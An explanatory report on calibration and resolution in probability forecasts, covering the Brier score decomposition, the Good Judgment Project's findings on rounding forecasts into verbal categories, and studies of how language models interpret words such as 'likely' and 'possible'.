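# Resolution as well as calibration when language models state forecasts in words

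## Calibration, resolution and what words do to a forecast

A probability forecast states the chance of an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to judge, since 70% is compatible with both rain and no rain, so researchers judge forecasters over many questions, looking for calibration and resolution. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the extent to which the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. People and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) often forecast in words such as "likely" or "a remote chance", and one word usually covers a range of probabilities. The method for calculating how much that range worsens a forecast comes from weather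 forecasting.

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. A second announces 10% on two mornings out of three and 70% on the third, and it rains on 10% and 70% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a test of calibration alone cannot tell them apart. But only the second helps somebody decide whether to hang out the washing, because the first merely repeats the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens.

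### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does distinguish between the two forecasters. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Over many days, the forecaster who repeats the base rate averages 0.21 and the other averages 0.13. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the formula varies. Brier's own version added the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every value on a yes-or-no question. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, halves that sum but reverses the sign, so higher scores are better.

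In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. His derivation was long, but the supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment on medical judgement, contains a shorter one that needs only school algebra.

Questions that received the same forecast form a category, numbered k. For each category, pₖ is the probability the forecaster stated, wₖ is the share of all questions that fall in it, and qₖ is the share of its events that happened. The base rate over all questions, b, is the average of the qₖ weighted by the wₖ. Σ means "add up over all categories".

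Within category k, a share qₖ of the events happen and cost (1 − pₖ)² each. The rest do not happen and cost pₖ² each. The average cost in the category is therefore

qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ.

Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns this into

(pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first piece vanishes if the forecaster states the right frequency. The second remains however well the forecaster chooses the number. Averaged over all categories, the second piece is b − Σwₖqₖ². The spread of the frequencies around the base rate, Σwₖ(qₖ − b)², works out as Σwₖqₖ² − b², and substituting one into the other gives the whole decomposition:

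Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σwₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty.

Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because lower values are better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when a tenth of them do. Higher resolution is better, and it can at most equal the uncertainty, which happens when every category contains only events that happened or only events that did not. A forecaster who always states the base rate has a single category with frequency b, so resolution is zero.

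The middle line of the derivation also shows that if an event's chance is q, stating p adds (p − q)² to the average penalty compared with stating q. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the probability they believe, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The penalty for small errors is small. Being ten percentage points off adds 0.01 on average, wherever on the scale it happens. MacKay estimates that over a hundred even-chance questions, a forecaster who is ten points off on each still has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities.

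Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets the three parts of the Brier score by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts with each replaced by the frequency observed in its category, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Calibration error is how much the replacement improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate. Siegert tried this on 27 years of computer forecasts of whether the coming European summer would be warmer than the last. The forecasts scored 0.139 as issued and 0.116 after correction, while the base rate scored 0.241, so resolution was 0.125 and calibration error only about 0.02. Correcting the forecasts with a smooth curve instead of five separate categories lowered the resolution to 0.113. With only 27 summers, some of the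 higher figure may well be luck.

### Four groups of questions

Suppose a forecaster faces four equally large groups of questions, whose events have chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The base rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 0.25. If the forecaster states the four chances exactly, the frequencies differ from the base rate by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The squares of these differences are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, which average to a resolution of 0.10. Calibration is perfect, so the Brier score is 0 − 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15.

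Suppose the forecaster now uses only two words, "unlikely" for the lower two groups and "likely" for the upper two. The "unlikely" events happen 20% of the time and the "likely" ones 80%, so a reader who takes the words to mean those percentages receives perfectly calibrated forecasts. But both categories now lie 0.3 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.09 and the score rises to 0.16. If the forecaster calls everything "possible" and the reader takes that as 50%, calibration is still perfect but resolution is zero.

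| What the forecaster states | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "unlikely" (20%), "likely" (80%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 10%, "possible" (50%) for the middle two groups, 90% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| "possible" (50%) for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Counterintuitively, the third row has three categories but does worse than the two-word vocabulary above it. Resolution depends on which cases share an expression, so the number of different expressions a forecaster uses is a poor guide to it. A forecaster who used one word for both the 10% and 90% groups, and another for both the 30% and 70% groups, would have no resolution.

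### The price of merging categories

Merging categories worsens the score by exactly the variance of the true chances inside the merged category, multiplied by the share of questions that fall in it. When the label stands for the average chance of its members, each member's score worsens on average by the squared distance between its own chance and that average, and the mean of those squared distances is the variance. The 10% and 30% groups each lie ten points from 20%, so their variance is 0.01. The 30% and 70% groups each lie twenty points from 50%, so their variance is 0.04. They contain half of the questions, so the score worsens by 0.02.

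Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, proved the rule for all proper scoring rules, though for the logarithmic score a different measure of spread replaces the variance. They use the term "grouping loss" for what a forecaster loses by giving the same probability to cases with different chances. In their example, a calibrated test gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. The group might still consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everybody is ill and another in which 20% are. The variance is then 0.16, and the score in that group is 0.24 when it could have been 0.08. No calibration check on the test would reveal this, because the errors in the two subgroups cancel. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to the confidence that language models attach to their answers. The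 true chances cannot be observed, so both papers estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by looking for subgroups that were given the same probability but have different frequencies.

The rule concerns the chances of the events, which may not vary in the same way as the numbers the forecaster would otherwise have written down. Suppose a forecaster writes 10% or 30% more or less at random on questions that all have a 20% chance. The difference between the two figures is noise and adds 0.01 of calibration error. Replacing both with "unlikely" removes that error, so the coarser language improves the score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) gives a formula for this balance. The loss from grouping depends on how much the numbers inside a group vary together with the outcomes, minus a penalty for how much they vary at all. Data such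 as the forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament can be used to test whether people's finer distinctions are information or noise.

Loss of this kind is also hard to repair afterwards. Suppose readers take "likely" to mean 60% when the events it describes happen 80% of the time. That misunderstanding raises the average squared error on "likely" questions by 0.04, and a table defining the word as 80% removes the whole increase. The table cannot separate the 70% cases from the 90% cases that were also called "likely", because any rule based only on the word treats them alike. Stephenson and colleagues had in mind the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which at that time issued its seasonal temperature probabilities in seven categories of unequal width. The top category ran from 70% to 100%, so only the forecaster, who still had the original figures, could tell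 a computed chance of 72% from one of 98%.

### Sharpness, AUROC and expected calibration error

Three other measures turn up constantly in the literature on language models, and each is easy to confuse with resolution.

Sharpness is how extreme the forecasts are. It depends only on the forecasts, so it requires no skill. A forecaster who tosses a coin and states 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible, but has no resolution and scores 0.50 on questions with a base rate of 50%. A timid forecaster might state 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% for the four groups above. The resolution is still the full 0.10, since the groups remain separate, but the calibration error of 0.056 leads to a mediocre score of 0.206. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution, which is perhaps why people often confuse sharpness with resolution. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion.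 Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, calls the variance of the forecasts "refinement" and, following an older usage, uses "sharpness" for the variation in outcomes that remains within categories.

People's forecasts can be sharp but have little resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and judged the probability that each cell was of a type associated with cancer. At the start, almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, yet their resolution was only about 0.05 to 0.06 out of a possible 0.25. One group then practised with an image classifier that gave cautious probabilities. Their own answers became less extreme and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but the researchers found no credible sign that their resolution,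 which reflects how well they told the two kinds of cell apart, had grown more than that of the other groups.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well forecasts are ranked. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. For forecasts of events, the bet is that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. With ties counted as half a win, the four exact forecasts have an AUROC of 0.85, replacing them with "unlikely" and "likely" gives 0.80, and calling everything "possible" gives 0.50.

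Sarfati and colleagues note that stretching or squeezing the probabilities does not change AUROC as long as their order stays the same. This is also true of resolution, which does not depend on the order at all. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time. Its resolution is the highest possible, its calibration error is 1, and its AUROC would be 0. A reader who knew to reverse every forecast would always be right. The difference matters in practice for forecasts in words, because AUROC requires somebody to decide first whether "plausible" ranks above or below "possible", and resolution does not.

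Resolution is also limited because it reduces a spread of frequencies to one number. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* compares two calibrated systems with the same base rate and the same resolution of 0.083. System A says 50% in two thirds of cases and splits the rest equally between 0% and 100%. System B always says either 21% or 79%. A doctor who treats whenever the chance exceeds 25% is better off with A, while a doctor whose threshold is 50% is better off with B. So a vocabulary can have respectable resolution and still separate cases poorly around the threshold that matters for a decision.

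Expected calibration error (ECE) is the measure that papers on language models report most readily. To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, take the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. ECE is zero in every row of the table above, including the last. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that a classifier that ignores its input can reach an ECE of zero, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, make the same point about a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

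*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that methods based on temperature scaling, a standard correction, lowered a model's confidence on all questions alike. This brought average confidence closer to average accuracy and produced a competitive ECE, but AUROC stayed poor. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty equal to the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model was shifting its confidence among a few values it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

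Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. They want a calibration score reported next to every benchmark result, and they consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the size of the numbers. That is fair when a user acts on the number itself. But they concede that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy, so a leaderboard that added only ECE would give a perfect calibration score to the forecaster who says 30% every morning. The Brier score is safer because it would give that forecaster 0.21, the full uncertainty term, rather than a perfect 0.

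### Words as categories

Murphy's decomposition assumes that forecasts take a limited number of distinct values. Numerical forecasts often take too many, so analysts usually sort them into bins. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sorts each agent's 350 predictions into ten bins of equal width. The score calculated from the three parts then differs from the actual Brier score by up to about 0.002, because the calculation treats every forecast in a bin as if it equalled the bin's average. This discrepancy is small, but the resolution also changes with the number of bins, and the data give no reason to use ten.

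Verbal forecasts, meaning forecasts given as a word or phrase, need no such choice because each word or phrase is its own category. All questions that a model called "very likely" form one category, and those it called "unlikely" form another. The decomposition is exact if each word stands for a single number. The formula for resolution, Σwₖ(qₖ − b)², uses how often the forecaster chose each word and how often the events then happened, but not the stated probability pₖ. Resolution can therefore be measured without deciding what percentage "likely" means. That decision is needed only for the calibration error, and hence for the Brier score as a whole. If a model may phrase its forecasts freely, however, resolution can be misleadingly high. A phrase that occurs once has a frequency of 0 or 1, so resolution looks close to perfect when there are nearly as many phrases as questions, even if the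 forecasts are uninformative.

In the literature, "verbalized confidence" commonly means a probability that a model writes as a figure in its text, so much of the research that seems to be about words is about numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the practice as prompting a model to state its confidence in words, but their example, "I am 80% sure", is a numerical forecast for the purposes of this report. The model could have written 79% or 83% instead, whereas "likely" has no such close alternatives. A model that uses percentages well may still use one word for half of them, so results for stated numbers need a separate test before they are applied to verbal forecasts. Models can also merge categories when they use figures. Wang and colleagues asked three open models for their confidence in answers to mathematics problems and found that most responses fell on a few high values,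 with fewer than 5% below 0.5.

A second difference, which cuts across the first, is what the probability refers to. Some studies ask a model for the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire by March. Others ask how sure it is that an answer it has just given is correct. The formulas are the same, but in the second kind of study the outcome is whether the model was right, so the base rate is the model's own accuracy and each model has its own uncertainty term. A model that gets 60% of its answers right has an uncertainty of 0.24, which is also the highest resolution it could in principle reach. For a model that gets 90% right, the limit is 0.09, so the better model may well show the lower resolution. In event forecasting, all forecasters who answer the same questions face the same uncertainty, so their resolution can be compared directly, but only within that set of questions, a limit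 MacKay stresses for tournament scores in general.

Some work falls between the two kinds. Sarfati and colleagues studied models that answer a question about a future event with a short free answer, such as the name of an organisation, and state their confidence that this answer will prove correct. The confidence still describes the model's own answer, so a different answer to the same question would need a different number.

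## The Good Judgment Project: what rounding forecasts into words costs

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds and authorised the invasion, which failed.

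*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story. An agreed definition of "a fair chance" would have prevented Kennedy's misreading, but even then, forecasts can lose accuracy when one expression covers many probabilities. The researchers measured how much accuracy forecasters lose this way and tested whether the finer distinctions people make about world politics contain any information.

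### Turning numbers into words

Friedman and colleagues took their data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research. IARPA supplied the questions, such as whether a candidate would win Russia's 2012 presidential election or whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Volunteers entered a percentage on a website and could revise it until the question closed. The study included only people who had made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year. This left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, made on average 76 days before the question closed.

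The project randomly chose some volunteers to work in teams and randomly chose some to receive an hour of training in probability. At the end of each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters". They generally beat the other participants in later years too, so their results were not just luck.

All these people forecast in numbers. To simulate words, the researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. They imitated four ways that American intelligence reports express probability. Phrases such as "we judge" or "we assess" indicate only that something is probably true, so they amount to two categories. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence amount to three. Strictly speaking, confidence describes how good the evidence is, but the researchers argue that analysts often use it to mean probability.

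The other two habits use scales of seven terms. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council published one with steps of equal width. Since 2015, *ICD 203*, the directive that sets analytic standards for the US intelligence agencies, has required analysts to choose from seven terms whose ranges are narrow at the ends and wide in between.

| Term | Equal scale (2007) | Official scale (2015) |
|---|---|---|
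| remote, almost no chance | 0–14% | 0–5% |
| very unlikely | 15–28% | 5–20% |
| unlikely | 29–42% | 20–45% |
| even chance | 43–56% | 45–55% |
| likely | 57–71% | 55–80% |
| very likely | 72–85% | 80–95% |
| almost certain | 86–100% | 95–100% |

The directive's outer ranges stop at 1% and 99%, but the researchers also put forecasts of 0% and 100% in those ranges. A forecast of 90% becomes 75% with two categories, 83% with three, 93% on the equal scale and 87.5% on the official scale.

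For each question, Friedman and colleagues calculated a group's average Brier score before and after rounding and took the percentage change. For example, a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 would be a loss of 25%. They treated the question as the unit of analysis because the thousands of forecasts of the same event are not independent evidence. The table gives the mean loss over all questions, with the median in brackets.

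| Group | Two categories | Three | Seven equal | Official seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

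Rounding forecasts to two or three categories makes everybody's forecasts much less accurate. Rounding to seven reduces accuracy only slightly for most people, and the better the forecaster, the more accuracy is lost on the coarse scales.

### Why the losses are largest at the extremes

The 562% figure is the average of the percentage changes on separate questions, not the change in the average score. Superforecasters had an average score of 0.093, and a 562% increase would take it to 0.62, but forecasts of 25% and 75% can never score worse than 0.5625, even if every one is on the wrong side of 50%. The average percentage change can be this large because the original scores on easy questions are tiny. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. Rounded to 25%, it scores 0.0625, which is 156 times as much.

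*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft, shows how much these easy cases matter. It covers 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. The superforecasters' average loss from rounding to two categories was 521%. Leaving out forecasts of 5% or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed reduced the loss to 330%. For forecasts made about twelve weeks or more ahead, the average loss was 162% and the median was 63%. Precision is therefore still valuable without last-minute certainties, but they account for much of the size of the largest losses.

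The same arithmetic explains why rounding to the official scale worsens scores so little. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 1% chance. The average score on them is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The equal scale moves these forecasts to 7%, which adds 0.06² = 0.0036 and makes the score more than a third worse. The official scale moves them to about 3%, which adds only 0.0004. Rounding matters less in the middle of the scale, where moving a correct 45% to 50% adds 0.0025 to a score of about 0.25 and makes it only 1% worse. Extreme forecasts were also common, with 19% of the data at exactly 0% or 100%.

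On the equal scale, superforecasters' mean loss grew toward the extremes, from 1.8% for "even chance" to 7.0% for "likely" and "unlikely", 16.2% for the next pair and 85.8% for "remote" and "almost certain". Superforecasters lost accuracy in all seven categories, so Friedman and colleagues are right that the existence of a loss does not depend on extreme forecasts, but the size of the loss depends heavily on such forecasts.

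Other forecasters gained less from precision at the ends of the probability scale. Across all participants, rounding the forecasts in the two outermost categories improved the score on the median question by 0.5%. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, the improvement was 7.5%. Presumably many participants had been overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts more cautious.

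The official scale has narrow categories at its ends, so its other categories have to be wider. In the 2015 draft, rounding to this scale made the score worse on 72% of questions, compared with 68% for the equal scale, although the average loss was smaller. That small average combines gains in some ranges with losses in others. Rounding improved the average score for forecasts in the "very unlikely" range by 20% for all participants and 8% for superforecasters. In the broad "unlikely" range, from 20% to 45%, superforecasters' average score worsened by 10%.

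### How many categories a forecaster can use

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely each person could usefully divide the scale. They rounded the person's forecasts into two equal categories, then three, then four, and tested each time whether the rounded forecasts scored worse than the originals. The person's threshold is the smallest number of categories at which the test no longer detects a loss at the 5% significance level. Superforecasters' thresholds averaged 11.3, with a standard deviation of 5.6. In the 2015 draft, the average over all 1,714 participants was 3.8. Thresholds calculated the same way for each question averaged 6.1 and exceeded seven on 42% of questions.

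When nothing restricted them, forecasters favored round numbers. Of all the forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten percentage points, another 25% were other multiples of five, and the remaining quarter or so were finer. But using less round numbers was not a sign of skill, since in the 2018 article, people who more often avoided multiples of ten did not have higher thresholds once the analysis allowed for their accuracy, training and practice.

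People who had taken the one-hour training course could use about 0.7 more categories than similar people who had not, and those in teams about 0.4 more. Education, numeracy and several measures of thinking style made no detectable difference. Because the project had assigned training and teams at random, Friedman and colleagues conclude that organisations can teach analysts to make finer distinctions and do not need to recruit mathematicians.

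However, the threshold is a statistical detection limit, so it depends on how many questions a person answers. More answers let the test detect smaller losses, so a prolific forecaster gets a higher threshold than an equally skilled one who answers less often. Friedman and colleagues concede that they cannot separate this effect from the benefit of experience.

Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that when a test finds no significant loss from rounding, the most likely explanation is that the loss was too small to detect, not that it was zero. Events that superforecasters put at 42% may happen slightly less often than those they put at 43%, even though the forecasters surely cannot reliably tell the two chances apart. In that case, the last digit contains some information. Lewis adds that superforecasters often choose values between multiples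 of five, such as 12%. If they could only distinguish steps of five points, this habit would be one of the few things they did worse than ordinary forecasters.

Lewis also maintains that rounding should not reliably improve accuracy. This is correct for resolution, which merging categories can never increase, but too strong for scores. Rounding can improve scores by moderating overconfident forecasts, as it did for ordinary forecasters at the extremes.

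The threshold can also err in the other direction. Suppose a forecaster uses only the eleven multiples of ten from 0% to 100%. Eleven equal categories would keep these values separate, so rounding would lose no information. But rounding replaces each forecast with the midpoint of its category, so 0% would become 4.5%. If the forecaster was good at recognising impossible events, the test might well report a loss. The figure of 11.3 is therefore better evidence that superforecasters can use more than seven categories than of how many levels of probability they can tell apart.

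### What midpoints do to calibration

The mismatch between midpoints and forecasts affects all the published losses. If a forecaster gives many events a 95% chance and 95% of them happen, the average score is 0.0475. Rounding to two categories turns each of these forecasts into 75%, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 and makes the score 84% worse. The forecasts were all the same before rounding, so rounding has not merged different forecasts, and the whole increase is calibration error. It would disappear if readers knew that this forecaster's "likely" means 95%.

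Now suppose that half of the events have a 95% chance and the other half 55%, and that the forecaster states these probabilities. Rounding them all to 75% again adds 0.04 to the Brier score. This time 75% is the correct frequency for the merged category, so calibration is still perfect and the whole loss is in resolution. Only this second case shows how coarse language removes the distinction between more and less likely events.

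Friedman and colleagues report changes in the whole Brier score, so their percentages mix the two effects. Forecasts on the border between categories add a further complication. With two categories, the researchers changed each 50% forecast to 25% or 75% at random, which worsens the Brier score by 0.0625 on average if the event really has an even chance.

Friedman and colleagues tried replacing each category's midpoint with the average of the forecasts that fell in it, so that a category full of forecasts near 100% received a higher value. In a footnote to the 2018 article, they say that their findings are robust to this change. In the corresponding footnote of the 2015 draft, they report that it reduced the losses for most groups, but that the remaining losses were still statistically significant. Some of the loss is therefore real, and the headline percentages for most groups are too high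 as estimates of the accuracy lost by using a well-defined vocabulary, though neither footnote gives figures.

Even this remedy measures lost resolution imperfectly. An average of forecasts equals the observed frequency only if the forecasts in the category were calibrated as a group. The 2018 footnote also describes averages that vary with the answers to each question. "Likely" could then stand for 70% on one question and 78% on another, but a reader who sees only the word cannot know which applies, so using these averages would make the loss look too small. A direct test would calculate how often events happened in each category before and after rounding, and compare the resolution in the two cases.

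The 2018 article's vocabulary makes this distinction harder to see. Suppose a forecaster separates likely from unlikely events but cannot make fine distinctions within either group. The article describes her as having excellent "discrimination" but not being "especially well calibrated". In the terms used here, she lacks resolution but might be perfectly calibrated.

### The illusion of rigour

Many intelligence officials object on principle to expressing likelihood in numbers. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council said it used words because numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency told its staff in 2015 that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

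The Good Judgment Project's data count against the objection that the extra digits in a forecast are noise, at least for questions that settle within months. A second objection is that readers will trust a number too much even if it is slightly informative. The tournament did not test this, since nobody made decisions based on the forecasts.

Both sides can find support in the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011 the CIA told President Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for something more explicit, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60% and another CIA official said 95%, a large disagreement that the phrase had hidden. But Obama, who reportedly heard figures from 35% to 95%, wondered whether the numbers "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him useful information.

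In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the second objection on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. The researchers randomly gave participants the intelligence assessments in either words or percentages. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

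The results count against the idea that numbers make people readier to act by creating an illusion of rigour. Among 199 officials who judged a single hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who judged three scenarios, numbers made no significant difference to support overall.

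The evidence that numbers make people more careful is less clear. The researchers converted each word into a percentage near the middle of its range on the equal scale, so "unlikely", which described the chance of killing or wounding civilians in the hostage scenario, became 35%. But a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which the researchers use elsewhere in the paper, found that people typically understand "unlikely" as about 16%. Officials who read the numbers may therefore have pictured a more dangerous mission than those who read the words. The experiment is evidence against the fear that percentages encourage recklessness, but it does not isolate the effect of stating the same probability as a number instead of a word.

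In the second experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,561 online participants made their own estimates. This experiment used random assignment, which the tournament lacked. Friedman and colleagues had defended the simulation by arguing that analysts who use an official scale must first decide where their judgement falls on it, and that nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether it means 70% or 90%. But people may judge differently when they have to answer in words, so rounding their numbers may not show what they would have said.

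The participants answered 35 questions, 30 about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five about future events. About half gave percentages, and the rest chose among seven terms. Officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than officials who used words. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. Number users gave more extreme answers: the officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the words. This excess certainty statistically accounted for the whole difference in scores.

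The size of the gap depends on what the words are taken to mean. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser first gave each term the average of the percentages that fell in its range for each question. When they used Mosteller and Youtz's typical meanings instead, the officials' gap shrank from 14% to 6%, though it remained significant. The gap also depends on skill. It was 5% among the officials without the worst quarter of participants, and there was no significant gap in the better half.

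This result is compatible with the tournament results because the two studies hold different things constant. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers reduced the percentages to the same seven categories as the words before scoring them, which removed any benefit from finer distinctions. The experiment therefore tests whether people judge better in words or in numbers when both are equally coarse, while the tournament study measures how much accuracy people who already think in numbers lose when their forecasts are made coarser.

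The effects of rounding and overconfidence may well combine differently for different forecasters. Someone who becomes overconfident when using percentages could lose more accuracy that way than by using a seven-word scale, which makes an untrained forecaster about half a percent less accurate. A superforecaster loses a good deal of accuracy when forecasts are rounded into seven equal categories, and there was no sign in the experiment that using numbers harms skilled judges. The two effects cannot simply be subtracted from each other, because the participants were different and most of the experiment's questions were about facts.

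The two kinds of harm also call for different remedies. Overconfidence is mainly a calibration fault, and the Good Judgment Project found that an hour of training reduces it markedly. For readers who might trust a figure too much, Lewis proposes keeping the figure and adding how much further work would be likely to change it. An analyst might put the chance of a famine at 12% and say that another five hours of work would probably shift the estimate by six points, whereas "fairly unlikely" would give the reader neither number.

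## How many probabilities language models can distinguish in words

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers forecast in percentages, which researchers later grouped into categories, but a language model that writes "likely" has chosen the word itself. How much information this loses depends on how many levels of probability the model's words can distinguish, and on whether the model uses them to do so. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested the vocabulary of 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

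### Eleven words without an event

Petridis and colleagues gave each model eleven expressions, from "impossible" through "possible" and "even chance" to "certain". They asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that "the event described by the word" would happen, without specifying an actual event. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because in early trials some models had treated higher numbers as less likely. Each model answered ten times for each expression.

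The human benchmark came from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which pooled 20 studies of what 52 expressions mean to people, mainly students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. Adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

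The models put the words in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The widest gap was on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at 37%. The models also disagreed with each other most on this word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average is closer to the models' 51%, which makes their figure look less odd.

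The models also put "unlikely" higher than people do. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, because "unlikely" is closer to 0 than "likely" is to 100. The models' averages add up to about 96. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore feel safer than the model's own estimate warrants. But the human norms are old, and their age may account for much of the apparent difference between models and people. In *Tidy Tuesday* (2026), which tabulates the answers of 5,174 survey respondents, "likely" averages 72.6 and "unlikely" 19, a sum of almost 92.

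Such mismatches affect only calibration, and a table of the model's meanings would correct them. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that people treat expressions built on "probable" and those built on "likely" as synonyms, so the eleven expressions have about nine distinct meanings.

### The same word with an event attached

A model's own estimate of how likely an event is can change the probability it assigns to a word describing that event. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker believes it is, say, "probable" that something is true, and asked for the probability in the speaker's mind. Sixty of the sentences contained statements that participants could not know to be true or false, such as that the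 speaker's boss has two pets. Another 60 contained true or false statements about common knowledge, such as the capital of Peru.

Whether a statement is true should not affect how a model reads the speaker's confidence in it. Yet the six models that best matched human readings gave numbers 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". People's readings shifted far less. Nine of the ten models again showed a gap, between 6 and 17 points, on a further 400 statements drawn from school science questions.

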